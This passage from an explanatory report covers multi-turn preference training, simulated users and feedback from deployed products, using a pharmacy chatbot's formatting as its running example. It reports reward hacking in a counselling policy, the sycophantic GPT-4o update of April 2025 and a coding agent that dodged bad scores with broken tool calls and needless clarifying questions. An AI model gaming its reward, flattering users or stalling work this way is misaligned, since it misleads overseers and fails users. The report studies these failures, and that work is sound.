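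Several other tests of the Qwen model differed more from the training pairs. When user and system instructions conflicted over several turns, its replies passed every check 25.0% of the time with SyRuP and 6.5% without it. On realistic, handwritten system prompts, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 23.0%. On a Chinese test of long conversations, it obeyed more individual constraints, but its score for unbroken runs of successful turns fell from 0.068 to 0.044. The pharmacy needs unbroken runs because one formatted message in ten is enough to confuse a customer.

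### Contrast over several turns

In ordinary multi-turn preference data, the two conversations in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so anything the shared history adds to both scores cancels out. A reward model trained on such pairs therefore gets no direct signal about the quality of the earlier replies. The synthetic turns that Graf and colleagues add before existing pairs have the same limitation.

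In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create pairs of conversations that differ at several turns. They cut an existing conversation at a random point and continue it twice, for up to five turns each time, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the better version, the assistant answers what the user asked. In the worse version, it invents a closely related request and answers that one well, and the researchers then delete the invented request and keep the answer. If the simulated user asks how to refill a prescription, the reply might clearly explain how to transfer one.

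They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 from Skywork's preference data and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They trained a second reward model on the Skywork pairs alone. Each model then chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies from an assistant at every turn of 1,000 three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the finished conversations and preferred those produced with the first reward model. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

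The extra pairs also raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly has single-turn items, from 85.7% to 87.2%. The increase came mainly from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly from 91.9% to 91.6%. Perhaps the pairs made the reward model better at detecting whether a reply answers the question, which would help with one turn or several. The experiment can't distinguish this from a specifically multi-turn skill, because it had no third reward model trained with 31,000 extra single-turn pairs. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, extra single-turn data produced much of the improvement.

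Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user in the test and served as the judge, so the result shows agreement with Gemini, not with people, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This circularity is less serious than it could be because Gemini wrote both sides of every training pair, so the reward model couldn't have learned simply to prefer Gemini's style. But if Gemini prefers headings, that preference would be treated as good judgement in the test.

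The worse conversations contain off-target answers, not badly formatted ones. A developer could adapt the method to formatting by generating two versions of a conversation, one where the assistant sees an operator's plain-text rule and one where it doesn't. The second conversation would gradually fill with lists, and the reward model would have to compare the two whole conversations under the same rule.

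### Crediting a reply for what follows

Whether a clarifying question is better than an immediate answer depends on what the user says next and what the model does with it. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore collect preferences between whole conversations and use them to estimate the value of each reply. In simplified form, with x the conversation so far and y the reply, the value is

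Q(x,y) = average chance that a judge prefers the finished conversation to a rival policy's − α · (drift from the reference model).

The average covers everything that could follow y. The question "Which prescription do you mean?" gets a high value if conversations that include it tend to end well. The policy then shifts towards high-value replies at every turn.

Shani and colleagues trained a small language model to teach random topics to a simulated student. They created the data by prompting Gemini, and preferences between lessons followed written principles of effective learning. Models trained on whole lessons clearly outperformed those trained turn by turn. In a second setting, where the model played a car dealer, training on preferences between whole conversations worked about as well as training directly on the sale price.

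Preferences between whole conversations give little information about any single reply. Suppose that dropping a recap from the third message raises a conversation's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a developer would need about 800 conversations with the recap and 800 without it. Most developers couldn't pay people to hold that many conversations for each habit they want to test, so they use simulated users.

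*CollabLLM* (2025) estimates the value of each candidate reply by having the model continue the conversation with a simulated user. The reward is the average of R*(t | g) over these continuations, where t is the whole conversation and g is the user's goal. A developer could define R* to penalize the amount of text the user has to read. A recap at every turn would then lower the reward, even if each one looked helpful by itself.

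### Formulaic replies in simulated counselling

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether multi-turn training prevents such habits. They studied reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward model's score without improving its replies. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, and the paper's main task is mental-health counselling.

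Their data already include much of what labels on bare questions lack. Clinical psychologists supplied the annotations used to train the reward model, and the policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, learned to write the next reply from 10,000 samples of real conversations. The researchers call this single-turn training because the policy writes only one reply per conversation, but the context includes the earlier turns.

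They compared training on the reward model alone with a method they call Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, is told which of them the reward model favours, and looks for bad habits among those. It can add one new penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the training reward becomes

r(x,y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply).

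When no reply in a sample triggers a penalty any more, the software removes it from the list.

MindEval provided an independent measure of quality. The policy counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. One of the five criteria, communication quality, covers whether replies sound natural or follow a template.

| Training over 200 steps | Best overall score | Overall score, steps 150–200 | Communication quality, steps 150–200 |
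|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.52 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.66 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the MindEval score peaked and then fell. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had identified, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two with penalties. The same thing happened in a creative-writing task, where almost every story came to include the word "galactic". The quality score there fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 56.0 without penalties, and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them.

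Some of the habits show up in formatting. In one conversation, a person said their irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone answered with a long recap, several phrases in bold, a list of three exercises and two questions. The policy trained with penalties gave a short reply asking what that had looked like in the moment.

Baldo and colleagues then switched to multi-turn training. Another language model played the patient, and the policy produced up to four replies per conversation. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and every reply received the average score as its reward. They thought the reward model might now penalise repetition, since its input included the policy's earlier "Okay"s.

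It didn't prevent the decline. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. With penalties, the MindEval scores stayed high. Dynalize found 13 habits in this run, including stacking several questions in one message, phrasing questions as a choice between options, writing numbered step-by-step plans, recapping what the patient had just said, and closing with a stock question.

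Multi-turn training alone therefore doesn't cure formulaic replies. The experiment isn't evidence against the methods of Shani and colleagues or *CollabLLM*, though, because its reward averaged scores for single replies and nobody compared whole conversations. The counsellors in the original data presumably didn't open most of their messages with "Okay", so the reward model had little chance to learn that this becomes tiresome. Dynalize has a similar gap, because in multi-turn training it applies each penalty once per conversation, so a numbered plan in all four replies gets the same penalty as a plan in one.

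The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply showed none of the known habits and the rejected reply showed at least one. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and training on it led to the same rise and fall. Baldo and colleagues describe the habits it produced as mostly different, but their list again includes stacked questions and multiple-choice questions, as well as a new fault, one-word replies such as "Night." The correction may have pushed some replies too far towards brevity.

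The list of habits warrants caution. It isn't surprising that the model that writes the penalties found stacked questions, formulaic openings and excessive length in every run, because its instructions mention them as typical examples. The same model also played the patient and judged the conversations in MindEval. Two other judges also put Dynalize ahead on the same conversations, by 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training, compared with 0.45 for the original judge, but no real patients took part in the evaluation.

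The first result is the most relevant to the pharmacy. The reward model was trained on expert judgements and received the conversation as input, yet the policy still became formulaic, so missing context can't be the whole explanation for such habits. Heavy optimisation against an imperfect reward model can also produce them.

### AI judges and long histories

Most of these methods use a language model as the judge at some point. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges predict existing preference labels in conversations with at least four user messages. It used GPT-4o to classify each message by its dialogue act, which is what the message does, such as asking, thanking or correcting. Users changed dialogue acts between consecutive messages about 70% of the time. A judge therefore has to detect when the latest message is, for example, a complaint rather than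 another question.

The researchers tried two prompts that draw on linguistics. One has the judge identify the dialogue acts before choosing a reply. The other has it compare the replies on principles of good conversation, including whether a reply contains unnecessary information. A "jury" starts with the first prompt, then uses the second and finally an ordinary one to settle any cases still undecided.

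| Judge | HH-RLHF | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 55.7% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 59.8% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o jury | 64.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Inf-ORM 70B (reward model) | 68.7% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Jury with Inf-ORM in place of the ordinary prompt | 67.0% | 84.2% | 83.1% |

The percentages for GPT-4o and the reward model aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o saw each pair of replies in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for the reward model. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o with the dialogue-act prompt gave contradictory answers for 15.9% of the pairs. With half credit for those, its accuracy would be about 67.8%, close to the reward model's. The jury's accuracy would be 66.6%, so its apparent advantage over the single prompt on this dataset comes from settling ties.

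Longer histories made little difference. With at least seven user messages, Inf-ORM scored 84.3% on WildFeedback and 77.6% on Nectar, almost the same as before. Ramnath and colleagues also found many pairs in which both replies were equally plausible. The preference label for such a pair is arbitrary, so no judge can predict it reliably.

The user speaks first in all these conversations, so the test doesn't show how judges handle an operator's instructions. Kim and colleagues ran a small check on this, in which 20 people compared 40 pairs of replies with the system prompt in view. They agreed with the AI judge in 69.6% of the judgements that weren't ties. But the check included only pairs in which the judge had preferred SyRuP to a rival method, so it can't reveal good replies from the rival that the judge had wrongly rejected.

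For a plain-text rule, software can check a reply for asterisks and measure its length, so the AI judge only has to decide whether it reads well as a text message.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the most direct comparison of simulated users with real ones. The researchers had 451 people work through 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools, and compared these people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback, while people made finer distinctions across eight aspects of quality.

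Such politeness could reverse what a policy learns about formatting. Suppose a list lowers the rating by 1 for users who dislike it and raises it by 0.1 for everyone else. If 20% of real customers dislike lists, a list lowers the average rating by 0.12. If only 2% of simulated customers object, a list raises the average by about 0.08, and training makes lists more common. A list lowers the average only when more than about 9% of users object.

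The instructions for a simulated user can also limit what it says. In MUSIC, the model that plays the user is prompted for the next question it would ask. Real users also thank the assistant, complain and correct themselves, as the dialogue acts in *AMULET* show. A simulated user that only asks questions is unlikely to write "please stop using bullet points", so neither the policy nor the reward model learns what a good reply would be.

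*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds a large gap for coding and writing tasks too. The 24 simulators it compares with real users miss some common behaviours and invent others. The paper presents combining two simulators with complementary strengths as a first step towards closing the gap, but this can't supply a behaviour that both simulators lack.

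Complaints about formatting may well be among the missing behaviours. The model playing the pharmacy's customer receives each reply with the asterisks included, as a phone would show it, but it was trained on so much Markdown that it may not object. A developer could instruct it to complain about asterisks, but would first have to know that real customers do.

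## Feedback collected from deployed products

Logs from deployed products can show whether customers complain about asterisks from unrendered Markdown, which replies they rate highly, which suggestions they accept and what they change afterwards. This feedback comes from people who needed the answer, and it includes context that single-turn preference labels lack, such as the system prompt and earlier turns.

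Ratings are explicit feedback because the user gives them on purpose. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as an edit or a rephrased question.

| Signal | What the product stores | Usual way to train on it | What it can reveal about format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | A mark on one reply | Train a model to predict the mark | Little, because the mark covers the whole reply |
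| Choice between two replies | Both replies and the user's pick | Treat it as a preference label | A preference, if the replies differ mainly in format |
| Accepted suggestion or edit | The text before and after the user acts | Reward text that the user keeps | The exact change, such as deleted bullets |
| Next message | The user's words | Correct the earlier reply | A complaint that names the fault |

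### Thumbs and hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of history. The training set had 100,000 replies with hearts and 900,000 without, so Meta must have drawn on roughly 100 million replies. At the same rate, a pharmacy that sends 1,000 messages a day would need about 270 years to collect as many hearts.

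A heart is also weaker evidence about format than a preference label. Both replies in a preference pair answer the same message, so a grateful user or a cheerful subject can't favour either one, but hearts have no such control. Suppose half of all conversations are practical and half are personal, that 0.02% of practical replies and 0.18% of personal ones get hearts, and that format has no effect on whether users give them. If 80% of practical replies contain a list but only 20% of personal ones do, plain replies will still get almost three times as many hearts as replies with lists. A reward model that is given the conversation can correct for this, but only if it learns to separate the subject from the format.

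Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with a different weight on predicted hearts in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

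| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1% to 19%, so a change of that size is barely detectable even with a million prompts.

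Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the model trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many closing questions like "How can I help you further?"

Reply length changed by no more than 2%, because the team had checked in advance that the reward model didn't favour long replies. They don't report counts of lists or headings. A developer worried about Markdown could similarly check, before training, whether the reward model favours it.

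The reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts predicted the change in hearts from real users well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher also had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Hearts may not be the cause, since people who already like the product probably give more hearts and return more often.

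### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination.

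Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering reply by 1, and three changes each raise it by 0.4. With only one change, the reply's score still falls by 0.6, and training at β = 0.1 divides its odds by about 400. With all three, its score rises by 0.2, and training multiplies its odds by about 7.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

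Formatting could go wrong in the same way. A tidy list makes a good first impression, and the user rates it before trying to follow it. If the ratings rewarded lists, a test based on ratings would count the extra lists as an improvement.

OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release. OpenAI says this mitigated much of the harm while it prepared the full withdrawal. Operators who write formatting rules into their prompts are similarly using instructions to counter a tendency from training, but they can't withdraw the model.

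### Choices between two replies

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. The choice is a preference label with the full context, made by the person who asked the question and who saw the replies on their own screen. A developer can use this label directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. OpenAI lists such choices among the measures it uses to test new models but does not say whether it also trains on them.

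These choices are far more efficient than hearts for studying format. If users pick the formatted reply 69% of the time, 100 choices put that rate about four standard errors above chance. If 0.1% of replies receive hearts, detecting a 10% relative change in that rate takes around 800,000 replies in each group.

Asking users to choose between two answers doesn't suit every product. A pharmacy that answers customers by text can't easily send two replies and ask which is better, and a voice assistant would have to read both aloud. A coding agent would have to do the same task twice, and the programmer would have to review both results. Side-by-side choices are easiest to collect in a chat window with room for two columns, which is also where annotators usually work.

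### Accepted suggestions and surviving edits

Some companies collect feedback on their products without asking users for it. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains on whether programmers accept these suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

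In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

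The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Annotators who compare two finished replies can't teach a model when to withhold a suggestion, because they never have the option of choosing no reply.

The training method strengthens or weakens the choices the current model makes, so it needs suggestions from that model. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, compared with about a week for a round of labels for Llama 2.

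Acceptance rates can reveal obvious formatting errors. For example, a programmer will probably reject a suggestion that inserts the backticks of a chat code block into a program. Acceptance is a weaker guide to style, because people may accept a correct line and tidy it up later, or accept it without reading it closely.

Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer, and described the work in a March 2026 post. According to daily.dev's summary, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company turned billions of tokens from real use into rewards and released a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* adds that each version had to pass quality checks, including Cursor's own benchmark, before release.

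The agent also learned to avoid bad scores by emitting broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary clarifying questions to postpone edits. Tab's simplified reward suggests how the questions could arise. If an edit earns p − 0.25 on average, where p is the chance that it succeeds, and a question earns nothing, then the agent scores higher by asking whenever p is below 0.25. A reward for edits that survive can therefore make models ask too many questions, whereas labels on isolated replies probably make them ask too few.

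### The next message

A user who types "please stop using bullet points" has told the developer what was wrong, which reply was at fault and what to do about it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how common such messages are in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with more than one turn. Of the 223 that remained after removing offensive and non-English ones, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

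| Type of feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
| The user repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| The user asks for something the reply should have included | 24 |
| The user points out an error and explains it | 18 |
| The user points out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| The user thanks or praises the model | 9 |

The researchers then used Mixtral, an open language model, to search all the multi-turn conversations in the dataset for feedback. It returned 173,859 examples, but many are doubtful. On the hand-checked conversations, only 43% of the passages Mixtral marked as feedback matched the researcher's annotations, and it found 58% of the feedback the researcher had marked. In samples from the two large chat logs, it marked feedback in 45% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and 49% of WildChat conversations.

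Training on the extracted feedback improved the model, but the gain may not have come from the feedback itself. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 8,000 replies that users had praised beat its original version in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and in 79% when negative examples were added. The same model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats won 75%. Since the original model had not been trained to chat, almost any good conversations would have improved it.

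WildFeedback, a 2024 dataset, contains about 20,000 WildChat conversations, roughly 3% of the total, in which users gave feedback such as complaints or requests for revision. It also includes pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Ramnath and colleagues found that, in long conversations, both replies perform the same dialogue acts in 64% of WildFeedback pairs, compared with 23% in HH-RLHF. These WildFeedback pairs are therefore more likely than HH-RLHF pairs to compare two ways of answering, rather than an answer with an apology or a question.

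### Rewriting the reply that drew a complaint

A user's complaint identifies a bad reply but doesn't supply a better one, so Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to write one. They first used GPT-4o to classify user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations, and found that 26.5% were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each criticised reply using the user's message, and used the rewrite as the preferred reply in a DPO pair.

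With OpenAI's o3 judging replies to real user messages, the model beat ChatGPT's logged replies 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on replies rewritten using the user's feedback. A version trained on replies rewritten without that feedback reached 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points.

Filtering mattered more. User messages are noisy, and some ask for worse replies. The full method discards a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and also removes low-quality examples. It raised performance on the user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without filtering. These figures appear to include a summary of each user's preferences, which the model could read during the test.

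The filter could bring back the original formatting problem. If a user objects to a list and the rewrite is a plain paragraph, a reward model that favors lists may score the rewrite lower, and the filter would then remove the pair from the data. Jin and colleagues gave their reward model the summary of the user's preferences, which should reduce this risk, but they don't report how it affected format. If user feedback contains information that language models can't detect, as the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims, any filter based on a language model may remove some of it.

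The same study estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversation histories and found that 77.1% preferred structured responses and 9.1% free-form ones. These figures are not strong evidence that users prefer lists, because the study defines "structured" as having a clear and logical flow, which well-organised paragraphs also have. It defines "free-form" as a casual, conversational style. The estimates also come from a language model's summaries, not from asking the users.

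### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewritten reply nor a reward model. They give the model the conversation x together with the user's next message o, and check how this would have changed the probability of each token in the original reply y. The training signal for token i is

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y).

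In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and replies "I said YES or NO only." The signal penalises the unwanted words after "YES". A complaint about bullets should work similarly. If the model's probability for a bullet mark falls from 60% to 5% once the complaint is in its context, the signal for that token is about −2.5, while the signal for the words in the list could stay near zero. This method can separate a reply's format from its content more directly than any other in this section.

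Training Qwen 3 8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations raised its score on IFEval, a software-checked test of following instructions, from 83.9% to 85.0%, or about six more correct replies on the test's 541 prompts. Training it on an equally large random sample of WildChat conversations raised the score to 84.5%, or about three more correct replies. An Olmo 3 model that had already been through preference training gained 0.2 points, or about one reply.

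The method adapted much faster to a single user. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, a smaller Qwen model beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. An operator that can train its own model might adapt it to a house style this way, if real readers react as consistently as the simulated user did.

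Unrelated messages do little harm. If a user asks for an email and then moves on to an arithmetic question, the signal is close to zero for the whole email. Requests for a new version are harder to interpret. A customer who reads a plain answer and writes "can you put that in a list?" may have wanted a list from the start, or may only want one now to take to the shop. In both cases, the method treats the request as evidence that the first answer should have been a list.

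More recent papers address which feedback to learn from. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes selective learning from user interactions, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies when a small model learns from feedback during use and when it decays.

### Who gives feedback

Any method that learns from feedback depends on who chooses to give it. In the data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted, negative examples outnumber positive ones by about 15 to 1. Users have more reason to correct a model than to praise it, because a correction can get them a better answer and praise usually doesn't.

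Suppose 90% of users like lists and 10% don't. If users who dislike a list complain 5% of the time and users who like one praise it 0.3% of the time, then 1,000 lists produce five complaints and about three compliments. A developer who counted messages would conclude that lists are unpopular. Heart reactions have the opposite bias because users can't object with them.

Conversations with extracted feedback were also longer, averaging 5.5 turns, well over twice the average for all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The pharmacy customer who likes the short answer about her refill time and puts the phone away leaves no feedback, and neither does someone who gives up on a confusing message and calls the shop. A developer can give more weight to groups that rarely respond, but not to people who never do. Feedback from a wider range of users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268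 users than with the same amount from ten.

The end user usually can't see the operator's instructions either. A customer might love a 900-character answer about side effects without knowing that the pharmacy set a limit of 320. She might give a thumbs-down to a reply that refers her to the pharmacist, even though the operator requires the referral. Meta had a similar problem when its heart model penalised replies that had rightly refused a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on their separate safety reward to compensate.

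An operator's rules would need a similar safeguard. Software could check a reply for asterisks and length, and count the customer's rating only if the reply passes. Han and colleagues suggest a related design, in which a reply's predicted hearts count only if the reply is helpful.

### Terms for consumer and business data

Developers also can't train on all the feedback that passes through their systems. The main rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had in force at the end of 2025 were as follows:

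| Developer | Consumer accounts | Business products and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on customers' data unless they opt in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's privacy setting allows it | Doesn't train on customers' content unless they opt in |

OpenAI warned on its help pages that it could train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user rated a reply, even if that user had opted out of training.

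Businesses have good reasons to want these limits. The pharmacy's logs contain names, dates of birth and prescriptions, and its system prompt may contain trade secrets. But as a result, the system-prompted use missing from most labels is also the hardest to learn from. Developers can most freely use conversations from their own chat applications, where they write the system prompt and the screen renders Markdown. Training on more of these conversations would add real needs and longer histories, but few instructions from outside operators.

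Tool outputs are less restricted. People also run coding agents from consumer accounts, and those sessions contain files, test logs and edits. Cursor is in an even better position because it writes the system prompt, runs the product and trains the model, so it can observe the whole context and the user's reaction. A company that only sells access to a model usually can't.

### Opt-in data, votes in editors and usage counts

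A developer can pay operators to share their data. OpenAI has offered some API customers free daily tokens for doing so, and OpenRouter gives a discount to users who let it classify their prompts. The customers who accept are more likely to be hobbyists and small firms than hospitals or banks. An operator could also share only its system prompt, which the developer could use to run conversations between the model and simulated users. This would solve half of the problem, because the system prompt would be real but the conversations would not.

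Votes inside working tools are another source of feedback. Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor VS Code, shows programmers two completions from different models as they work on their own files and records which one they accept. These votes provide little evidence about headings or lists, because a completion goes straight into the code.

In some customer service products, the model only drafts a reply, and an employee edits it before sending. The employee knows the company's rules better than the customer does and, unlike most annotators, sees the customer's question and record. If employees at a pharmacy keep deleting the same bold heading, each draft and its edited version form a preference pair that differs only in format. The pharmacy would still have to agree to share these edits, or train a model on them itself.

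Providers could also publish how many system prompts ask for plain text, set a length limit or mention a phone, leaving out any category small enough to identify a customer. A developer could then generate synthetic system prompts in the same proportions. If 10% of real prompts set a length limit but only 1% of the synthetic ones did, the developer could write more that do. The counts would not include customers' reactions to the replies, so annotators or AI judges would still have to supply the preferences.
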